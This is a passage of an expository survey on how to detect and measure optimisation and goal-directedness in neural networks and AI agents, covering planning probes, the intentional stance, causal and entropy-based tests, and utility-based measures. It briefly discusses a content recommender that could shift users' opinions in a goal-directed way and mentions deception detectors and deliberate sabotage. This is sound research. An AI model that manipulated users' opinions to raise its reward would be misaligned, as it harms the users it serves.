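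Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used both methods on a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines this network with a tree search, but they studied the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle the player makes the first move, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third move.

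They replaced the network's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this in a middle layer at the square where the third move would end lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same at the most influential of the 61 unrelated squares lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to cut 50% to 37%. A probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when they trained it on a network with random parameters.

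This is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But the puzzles are not typical of chess. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply ended on the same square as the first move, often because it captured a sacrificed piece, and the results were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play per puzzle, and say they didn't test whether the network compares several lines, "what one might call search". Their test therefore requires only look-ahead, while Hubinger's definition would also require the network to consider alternatives and score them.

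According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), training pushed the network to match how often an external tree search had visited each move, so the network may have learned to reproduce some results of that search without running a search itself. The same study finds that priors learned in training override the network's look-ahead, so a network can contain a look-ahead mechanism without always acting on it.

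### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a more demanding test. They say a system plans if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes on to four targets and can make the level unsolvable with one wrong push. The agent had no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. It repeats its internal computation three times before each action.

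The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, whether the agent would later step on to it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, which resembles bidirectional search. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate.

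They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the agent's internal activity so that it would represent the long route as its plan. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using random probes. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer altered | Agent's own route | Same, random probes | Route of a box | Same, random probes |
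|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This shows that the agent's plans affect what it does. The evidence that it evaluates them is less direct, mainly examples in which it drops a route that won't work and forms another. Those examples look like search, and they go further than the chess result because the agent revises its options. But Bush and colleagues didn't find a separate objective that scores the routes, so whether the agent meets Hubinger's definition depends on how explicit an objective has to be.

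### Planned words in language models

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, but planning the last word of a line before starting it helps to finish a rhyming couplet well. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) cites evidence from 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku holds such a plan at the line break. The paper distinguishes two standards of evidence. The weaker requires only that a probe can read information about the later word in advance. The stricter requires researchers to show, by replacing internal activity, that the model uses that information. Neither requires the model to have considered a different rhyme, so a model that picked the first rhyme it came to and wrote towards it could pass both.

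In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in Qwen-3 models of different sizes. A model that is about to write "an apple" has to prepare for "apple" when it chooses "an" over "a". They found this kind of planning in the model with 4 billion parameters. In a harder test, they strengthened a rhyme word inside a model and checked whether it adapted the earlier words of the line to suit. The models often wrote the rhyme word, but that is easier than preparing for it. The results for preparation were "mostly negative", although models with 8 to 14 billion parameters came closer. Since the results improved with size, they don't rule out fuller planning in larger models.

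Whether researchers detect planning can also depend on their method. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reproduces the line-break finding on openly available models. Methods that analyse the residual stream, the main channel between a transformer's layers, worked for factual recall but not for planning. Planning appeared in finer-grained features and in how the models moved information between words. The paper describes the models' behaviour as early and irrevocable commitment. If a model never reconsiders a rhyme, any comparison with other rhymes must happen before it commits, so a test for search would have to look for rejected candidates before that point.

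## Optimisation as the best explanation of behaviour

We can predict that a chess program will move its queen out of danger by assuming that it is trying to win, without finding a search inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this method the intentional stance. We treat a system as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires, then work out what such an agent would do. In his physical stance, we predict behaviour from the system's parts and the laws of physics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses his chess example and warns that the usefulness of such language does not prove that a machine really has beliefs.

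Optimisation can be defined without that proof. On this view, a system optimises when describing it as pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour better, or more briefly, than describing its mechanism does.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. Saying that a thrown stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the whole path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat the room when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without looking ahead. Its goal can be stated in a few words, while a full description of the network is a huge list of numbers, so it is a clear case of optimisation by this standard. Hubinger's definition would exclude it if it contains no search.

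### When a goal shortens the message

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* puts the criterion in terms of message length. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is takes some number of bits, and is worth doing only if it shortens the description of what happens by more than that number.

Comparing description lengths deals with targets that an observer picks to fit the result. Suppose 30 coin flips produce an irregular string. Listing the flips takes 30 bits. The claim that a mind wanted exactly this string has to include the string, so it takes the same 30 bits plus the bits needed to say that such a mind exists. If that takes another 20 bits, the full description is 50 bits long, and the goal does not help explain the string.

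Suppose a child scatters 30 coins every morning, and every evening the coins show the same irregular string. Listing the ten evenings' results separately would take 300 bits. Stating the goal once still takes 50 bits and covers all ten evenings. The first evening's evidence is used to identify the target, and from the second evening on, stating the goal takes fewer bits than listing the results. Yudkowsky compares this to a business whose revenue has to exceed its costs.

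He adds that there must be no better description that avoids goals. If a coin always lands heads, we can say so without adding that it wants to. The rule "These coins always end up in this order" is as short as a statement about somebody's wishes, but it doesn't predict what will happen if the child glues one coin down the wrong way up. Anyone who knows that a neighbour is restoring the string can predict that the neighbour will prise the coin loose. Yudkowsky thinks goals explain behaviour best when people can disturb a system enough to make its steps unpredictable, while its final result stays predictable.

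### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. A "device" hypothesis is a rule that gives an output for each input. An "agent" hypothesis is a goal, and it predicts the actions that would best achieve that goal, with some allowance for mistakes. The probability that each group of hypotheses gives to the observed behaviour is a weighted average over its members. If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

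P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only goals they allowed were reaching one of the balloons. A device's move depends only on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are four moves and six kinds of cell, so there are 24 situations and 4²⁴ (about 3 × 10¹⁴) possible fixed rules.

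The table gives their results in bits, calculated as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the moves under each group. This is also the length of the shortest message that would convey the moves to someone who assumed that group.

| What the triangle does | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device |
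| Goes straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93.0 | 43.7 | Agent |
| Makes 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device |

Each bit of difference doubles the odds. For the straight path, the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow path is also attributed to an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach and the device rules explain the moves even less well.

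The method can only choose between two explanations, so a high probability for one may mean only that the other is worse. In the random case, it gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but both explanations describe the moves poorly, since guessing each move with probability 1/4 would take only 200 bits.

### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that the Bayesian comparison could count a rock as an agent if it happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is very good at stopping the water, and the comparison uses only what a system actually does. They also point out that a single choice between two actions is already so short to describe that no goal could compress it.

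Their own test is whether a system would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. The rock, by contrast, would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. An experimenter can then vary the ice and the cheese:

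| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that is trying to get the cheese, and has had enough trials to learn about each change, will choose right, left, left and right. A mouse that always runs right does equally well in the first row, so we can tell the two apart only by making the changes.

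Further experiments can show what the mouse's goal is. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments correctly identify decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that the agents choose optimally and can learn of every change.

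The test can expose influence that designers overlooked. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, and others had earlier proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, not for actual clicks, so that changing people's opinions would not increase its reward. But developers often build such models from data on past users. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the data would change, which would change the model and then the recommender's policy. By the causal test, the recommender would be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

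Whether a thermostat passes the test depends on whether its designers count as part of the system. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat fails because it still switches the heater on when the room is cold. A thermostat together with its designers passes, because they would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Likewise, training by reinforcement learning passes, while the policy it produces usually fails once training stops. Kenton and colleagues think that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents comes from the process that created them. A policy with fixed parameters could still pass if it could learn about a change from its inputs, as a language model may when a user explains that two commands have swapped meanings.

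### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The causal test gives only a yes-or-no answer about whether a system contains an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted to measure how goal-directed a system is. They also object that the causal test depends on someone labelling certain variables as "mechanisms", the rules that govern the other variables. Under the test, the same mouse counts as an agent only if the model includes these labels.

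Their measure is how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see it. The mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The proposed utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

For each level of success, the method takes the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of skill. In this example, each such behaviour moves towards the cheese with probability

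e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures how strongly the choice depends on utility. At β = 0 the mouse is tossing a coin, and as β grows it becomes certain to go for the cheese. The best prediction of the real mouse comes from β = ln 2, or about 0.69. Then e^β is 2 and e^−β is 1/2, so the probability is 2/2.5 = 0.8.

That prediction gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or −0.72 bits. A coin toss gives −1 bit. The mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness is the difference, 0.28 bits (0.19 in the natural logarithms that MacDermott and colleagues use). A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0. In general,

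MEG = max over β of E[log₂ π_β(action | situation) − log₂(1/n)]

where π_β is the predicted behaviour, n is the number of actions and E is the average over what the system really does. If there are several decisions, the terms add up.

Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. The score is always zero for a goal that the system's decisions cannot affect. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28 bits, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such scores a minus sign, since the mouse acts against that utility function.

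If nobody knows the goal, the method takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. The trick with the 30 flips could then work again, since any fixed behaviour perfectly maximises some function of its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues prevent this by letting people define goals only over chosen results, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. For the same reason, they say it wouldn't be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

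One test of the measure used a small grid world with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. Optimal policies were calculated for goals of one to four squares. In natural-log units, the score for the true goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Doing well at an easier goal is generally weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it, because more policies do well at it. When the method had to infer the goal, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because an agent following the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it seemed to have a narrower target.

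### Trained networks and language models

Calculating these scores for a large network could be impractical. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead train a classifier to tell which of two sources a policy came from. The first source picks a policy at random, while the second picks a reward function at random and finds a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second source divided by its probability under the first. If both sources are equally common and the classifier gives an 80% probability that a policy came from the second, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

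The experiment used 10,000 small generated environments, each with ten states and four actions, and staying put was always an option. Policies that scored as more goal-directed stayed put less often and kept more states within reach.

Xu and Rivera compared training language models by correcting one random token (a word or part of a word) in each text with training them by correcting every token. Correcting only one token was meant to resemble a goal that is rarely rewarded, which requires looking further ahead. A classifier trained to detect the difference from the internal activity of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on one set of maths problems could still detect it on another. It also placed models trained on ten tokens per text between the two. The classifier detected a difference in how people had trained the models, but this is far from showing that any of them had a goal.

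Tests of behaviour have to separate goals from ability, since a model may fail at a task because it can't do it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how far a model uses the abilities it has. A model falls short if it can do each part of a task separately but leaves parts out when it has to combine them. Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed by this measure.

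*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also begins with tests of ability, then varies the environment. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with goals it had to reach on the way to others. But harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected it. This sensitivity counts against describing the agent by a single fixed goal. The study also uses probes to check whether the agent's internal activity contains information about the goal.

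*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) is more sceptical of such language. Playing a character who betrays friends doesn't reveal what an actor wants or how the actor will behave off stage. Likewise, the goals a model seems to have in a staged test may not predict its behaviour elsewhere. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds the intentional stance often helpful for language models, but says that their beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. Researchers who try to change a model's beliefs may only get it to play a role. These are good reasons for caution about particular tests, and they fit the criterion, because a goal that describes only one scenario does little to simplify the explanation of a model's behaviour.

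### An observer who knows everything

Explaining behaviour by goals is useful partly because people can't follow every detail of a mechanism. This revives the worry that nothing would be an optimiser to someone who knew everything. Yudkowsky accepts a similar view, that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need the intentional stance even for humans, because it could treat their brains like the moving parts of a machine.

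Orseau and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw, since they define agency relative to an observer and deliberately include the observer's knowledge and biases in their probability. Their definition is consistent but inconvenient for judging whether an AI is dangerous, because the AI doesn't become safer when its observer learns more.

The objection doesn't apply to maximum entropy goal-directedness, which compares the goal with random guessing rather than with the best mechanical description. The mouse would still score 0.28 bits even if we had a complete account of its brain. However, the score is stable because the measure drops Yudkowsky's requirement that no simpler description will do. Suppose a coin always lands heads, and a lamp lights whenever it does. The coin scores the maximum of 1 bit for the goal of lighting the lamp.

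The causal test excludes the coin without relying on anyone's ignorance. If someone rewires the lamp so that it lights on tails, the coin still lands heads, whereas a person who wanted light would turn the coin over. An observer who knew everything would know both facts. The causal test is therefore the best reply to this objection, although it depends on the choice of variables.

### Which goals and mechanisms to allow

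The triangle that changed balloons counted as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for changes of goal. With one fixed goal, the agent description takes 132.9 bits instead of 43.7, while the device description takes 93.0. The odds for the same moves then go from about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent to about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device. In another test, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the method classified it as a device. Orseau and colleagues say one might be tempted to describe it as wanting to avoid walls, but the method didn't test that description because avoiding walls wasn't on the list of goals.

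Allowing every possible hypothesis creates a different problem. If a device can be any computer program, it can be a program that contains a goal and a planner that pursues it. The shortest device description is therefore longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs for running time as well as length. But their set-up doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so this penalty might make everything look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a larger penalty on complicated goals.

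The other tests depend on a similar choice. If a causal model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, Kenton and colleagues' procedure labels the mouse's position as the goal. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score may be misleadingly low if nobody measures what a system is aiming at. The score can also change when the system is in new situations, even if its policy stays the same.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) notes that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) shows that even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it acts, although the "actions" exist only in the interpretation. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the situation.) Maximum entropy goal-directedness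 would give a machine with no outputs a score of zero, since it can't affect anything.

A result that depends on the hypotheses can still be informative, because once the list of goals and rules is fixed, the behaviour determines which of them fits best. Running in circles, for example, does not look purposeful whichever balloon we choose as the goal. But a claim that a system is an optimiser is incomplete without the list.

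### Gradient descent and the causal test

If the loss function changes so that raising a parameter now increases the error, gradient descent starts to lower that parameter. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that this makes gradient descent an agent by Kenton's definition. Altair agreed that this makes sense under that definition, but thought it was far from what people normally mean by "agent". In his view, agents need a utility function to choose between uncertain results, whereas gradient descent just follows the slope. Someone replied that having a utility function is no better a dividing line, because everything has one if trivial utility functions count.

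Kenton and colleagues accept that training can pass the test, so this dispute is about the word "agent". As a test for optimisation, it gives the right answer for training, since gradient descent is a standard example. Natural selection should also pass, because if thick fur stopped helping animals to survive, later generations would tend to have less of it. The thermostat is an awkward case because it passes only when considered together with its designers.

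## The choice of baseline and unit when measuring optimisation

Two people can agree that a driver is trying to reach the airport quickly and still disagree about how much optimisation the driver is doing. The amount, measured in bits, depends on the baseline, which here is how likely a quick trip would be without that optimisation. It also depends on whether the measure only ranks earlier arrivals as better or also counts how much better they are.

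### Forgetting the driver

*Meaning and Agency* (Demski, 2023) discusses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns but is confident of arriving. Suppose the trip has ten junctions with three exits each, and the friend takes the only route that reaches the airport in time. The score that Yudkowsky's formula gives the friend depends on the choice of baseline.

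| Driver in the baseline | Chance of arriving in time | Friend's score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who picks exits at random | 1 in 59,049 | 15.8 |
| Someone who follows unreliable road signs | 3/4 | 0.4 |
| The friend, as the passenger really expects | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Demski finds the random driver artificial. The passenger already expects his friend to drive competently, so the friend gets almost no credit when measured against the passenger's real expectations. To get the high score, the passenger has to forget the friend's competence but keep everything else he knows about the city and the car. Demski says it may be clear how to do this in many cases, but he suspects an algorithm would need an "agency detector" to pick out what to forget. If so, the measure could be used to check a suspected agent but not to find agents.

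### A hypothesis of no optimiser

On Yudkowsky's account, people can use the baseline without believing it. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes the score as how surprising the result would be if there were no optimisation processes around. People can work out what that hypothesis predicts even when they are sure it is false.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that every measure needs a baseline hypothesis, even those that seem not to have one. Suppose someone lists a million ways the laws of physics could break, adds the outcome in which they hold, and ranks that outcome top. If we merely count outcomes, the world scores about 20 bits for obeying the laws of physics. Counting treats all the outcomes as equally likely, which is itself a very bad baseline. Another commenter thought that choosing the default was "the entire problem". Tacos are easier to get in Berkeley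 than in a desert, but the measure can reflect this only if the baseline already does.

One of Demski's readers found the act of forgetting less strange than Demski did. A walker who expects a forest at the top of a hill but finds rows of houses can use that expectation as the baseline. Someone who admires a friend's competence can imagine a typical person in the friend's place. Demski agreed that people can do this, but doubted that it had a satisfying mathematical version.

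Once someone states the "no optimiser" hypothesis, the score is definite, and for a robot that tidies rooms we can even test the baseline by removing the robot. "No optimiser" is less clear for natural selection. It could mean that organisms reproduce and mutate but no variant leaves more offspring than another, or that nothing reproduces at all. An eye is improbable either way, but by very different amounts, so a score in bits means little unless the hypothesis is given with it. Stating a hypothesis also doesn't help with Demski's problem of finding unknown agents, because someone who suspects that a neural network contains an optimiser may not know which part to imagine removing.

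The same reader suggested comparing a system's path with all the paths it could have taken. The optimiser's own path is among them, but it makes little difference to the average if most of the others do much worse. This comparison doesn't require finding the agent, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each path. The reader accepted this, and thought that optimisation is only meaningful relative to some expectation. Demski replied that Flint's definition needs no such comparison, because it depends only on where the whole system tends to go. That is true for deciding whether a system optimises, but measuring how strongly it optimises requires a similar choice, because the sizes of the basin and the target set depend on how we count states.

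### Endorsement

Demski's own proposal uses honest beliefs as the baseline. Suppose Alice and Bob both think a tossed coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, and Bob then looks at it. If Alice learned that Bob was now 99% sure of heads, she would become 99% sure too. In Demski's terms, Alice endorses Bob's belief about X if

P_Alice(X | Bob's probability for X is p) = p

Alice can endorse choices in a similar way. She sees Bob as optimising a utility function if, on learning what he chose, she would choose the same thing in order to maximise that function. The passenger sees the friend this way, since anyone who wanted to reach the airport and didn't know the roads would copy the friend's turns.

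Demski hoped to turn this yes-or-no test into a matter of degree by comparing advisers. If Alice would follow Carol even after hearing from Bob, but not the other way round, she trusts Carol more. He expected these comparisons to form a consistent ranking, but a commenter found a counterexample. Alice has to guess a hidden coin. Bob looks at it and names the wrong side one time in four, while Carol is wrong one time in a hundred. Dave raises his hand exactly when Carol is wrong. Alice always follows Bob after hearing from Dave, because Dave's signal alone tells her nothing about the coin. She always follows Carol after hearing from Bob. But she doesn't always follow Carol after hearing from Dave, because when his hand is up she does the opposite of what Carol says.

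The reader who suggested comparing all possible paths also objected that children are plainly agents, even though adults do nearly everything better and would not copy them. Demski replied that children surprise him often enough in pursuit of their own goals, and that one could also judge them from the viewpoint of an observer with less time or data. The second reply again requires choosing a baseline, because someone has to decide how limited that observer is.

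### Replacing ranks with utilities

Yudkowsky's score depends only on the order of the outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests that the second best of three outcomes should score higher if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is nearly as bad as the worst. Its first attempt at such a measure sets the utility of the worst outcome to zero. The score is then the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one, converted to bits.

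If three fair coins are tossed and the utilities of zero, one, two and three heads are 0, 1, 2 and 100, the expected utility is 13.6, of which HHH contributes 12.5, or 92%. HHH scores 0.12 bits, compared with 3 on Yudkowsky's measure. Adding an impossible outcome worth minus a million raises HHH's score to nearly 3 bits, because every possible outcome is then about a million above the worst, and HHH contributes almost exactly an eighth of the expected utility measured from there.

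*Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects the formula for this sensitivity to impossible outcomes. However, adding a terrible outcome raises the score towards Yudkowsky's, rather than making it as low as one likes, as the paper claims. The formula also fails to achieve its original aim. The second best of three outcomes always scores 0 bits, however good it is, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total.

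Altair had tried a simpler measure in 2012, roughly the change in expected utility divided by the size of the initial expected utility. A rise from 1 to 2 then scores 1. But if we add 9 to every utility, which doesn't affect anyone's choices, the same change is a rise from 10 to 11 and scores 0.1.

### Six conditions

In a follow-up later in 2023, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel listed what a measure based on utility should do. The score compares a baseline distribution with the distribution that an action produces, and they wanted it to meet six formal conditions:

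1. Small changes in the distributions or utilities never make the score jump.
2. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Adding the same number to all the utilities doesn't change the score.
4. The score is zero if expected utility is the same as under the baseline.
5. An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
6. If an action is a lottery between two distributions, its score is the matching average of their scores.

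Conditions 2 and 3 exist because a utility function, like a temperature scale, has no natural unit or zero. Condition 6 means that every outcome has its own score and an action's score is the average. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted this because entropy is also an average, of the information in individual outcomes. They also informally required the measure to be interesting and not weird.

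The six conditions leave very little choice. By condition 6, there is a number f(x) for each outcome x, and the score is the average of f. By condition 5, f must rank every lottery exactly as the utility function u does. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that f is u multiplied by some positive number a, plus a constant. Condition 4 fixes the constant, because the average of f under the baseline must be zero. The result is

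score = a × (expected utility after the action − expected utility under the baseline)

Only the scale a remains to be chosen. It can depend on the baseline and the utility function, and it has to halve when all the utilities double. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had proposed two measures that both have this form. One measures the action's gain in standard deviations, and the other divides the gain by the largest gain possible. The table applies both measures to someone who always leaves exactly two heads showing, with a fair toss as the baseline.

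| Measure | Utilities 0, 1, 2, 3 | Utilities 0, 1, 2, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's, in bits | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviations gained | 0.58 | −0.36 |
| Share of the largest possible gain | 0.33 | −0.13 |

The utility measures are negative in the last column because two heads for certain are worth less there than the one-in-eight chance of 100 from a toss. This is useful to know, but we can already get it from expected utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel concluded that their conditions more or less restate expected utility, but left open whether a clever choice of *a* could produce something more interesting. That seems unlikely, because *a* is a single number for any given baseline and utility function, so it can't change which of two actions scores higher or the ratio between their scores.

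Yudkowsky's measure fails conditions 1, 4 and 5. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. The first action always gives the middle outcome. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so the action scores 0.58 bits. The second action gives the best or the worst outcome with equal probability, so it scores 1.58 bits half the time and 0 otherwise, averaging 0.79. The second action scores higher although its expected utility is 2, compared with 3 for the first. Doing nothing averages 0.72 bits, so the first action scores less than doing nothing even though it raises expected utility from 2.33 to 3.

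Whether this is a fault depends on what the measure is for. A reader questioned conditions 4 and 5 with the example of someone who wants to maximise income and can either take a menial job or get away with robbing a stranger at gunpoint. If the job pays more, condition 5 gives it the higher score, although the robbery is harder to carry out. One reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation. Yudkowsky's measure is based on how rare a result is, so it was unlikely to meet conditions about how valuable the result is.

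### The least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that gives up condition 6. It starts from a way to measure how much an action disturbs the world, whether for better or worse. The optimisation score is then the smallest disturbance that would have raised expected utility at least as much. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

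D(p‖p′) = Σ p log₂(p/p′)

Here p is the baseline, and p′ ranges over every distribution with at least as much expected utility as the action achieved.

Suppose a task can only succeed or fail, and an action raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5. On Garrabrant's measure, the least disturbance that does as well is that change itself, so the action scores 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.53 bits. On Yudkowsky's measure, a success scores 3.32 bits and happens half the time, so the action averages 1.66 bits. Doing nothing scores 0 on Garrabrant's measure but averages 0.33 bits on Yudkowsky's, because one attempt in ten succeeds anyway.

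| Chance of success after the action | Yudkowsky's average score | Garrabrant's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no change) | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 2.99 | 2.54 |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 5.51 |
| 1 | 3.32 | infinite |

The last row follows from the order of the two distributions in the formula. Failures have nonzero probability under the baseline, and no finite disturbance of this kind removes them completely. If we swap p and p′, certain success scores 3.32 bits, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure, and raising the probability of success to 0.5 scores 0.74 bits instead of 0.53. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say other measures of disturbance are possible, but the choice matters when comparing a reliable machine with a perfect one.

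Garrabrant's measure counts only the smallest change that would achieve the same expected utility. In the case with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the action that always produces the middle outcome changes the world drastically, since it rules out the other two. But a mild shift of the probabilities from a third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 would also raise expected utility to 3, so the action scores only 0.14 bits, the size of the mild shift.

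When expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would repair the damage. A fall in the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1 scores −0.53 bits. The gamble between the best and worst outcomes scores −0.02 bits, so Garrabrant's measure ranks it below the sure thing, as condition 5 requires. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say this way of scoring suits accidental damage. For deliberate sabotage, they would use the smallest disturbance needed to do that much harm, which is 0.74 bits for the fall from 0.5 to 0.1.

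Garrabrant's measure meets the first five conditions, but it applies only to whole distributions. Unlike Yudkowsky's measure, it can't quantify the optimisation in one particular success.

### Utility as description length

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects utility with bits in another way. An efficient code gives probable outcomes short descriptions, with −log₂ P bits for an outcome of probability P. Wentworth starts from a utility function and constructs a model in which better outcomes are more probable:

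P(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z

Here α is any positive number, and Z is the sum of 2^(αu) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Describing x then takes log₂ Z − αu(x) bits, so each extra unit of utility shortens the description by α bits. Maximising expected utility is therefore the same as minimising expected description length. For builders, the model says there is probably a house, so building one reduces the number of bits needed to describe the world.

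Suppose there are three coins, the utility is the number of heads, and α = 1. The model is then three biased coins that each land heads two times in three. If we double the utilities, each of these coins lands heads four times in five.

| Outcome | Bits if utility is the number of heads | Bits if all utilities double |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 1.75 | 0.97 |
| Each outcome with two heads | 2.75 | 2.97 |
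| Each outcome with one head | 3.75 | 4.97 |
| TTT | 4.75 | 6.97 |

A fair toss takes 3.25 bits on average in the first column, so someone who turns all the coins heads up saves 1.5 bits. In the second column the average is 3.97 bits and the saving is 3. The person's preferences and actions are the same, but the saving has doubled. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* accepts the equivalence but concludes that it gives no useful measure of optimisation, because the bits are only renamed units of utility. Wentworth himself points out that there is a different model for every α.

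A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suspected that the utility scale could be meaningful, because real systems often choose better options more frequently without always choosing the best. The commenter was asked in reply where the scale would come from. One could fit it to behaviour, as the maximum entropy measure of goal-directedness does with β. The mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time does so at odds of 4 to 1, so getting the cheese would be worth 2 bits more than missing it. But these bits measure how consistently the mouse chooses, not how much it changes the world.

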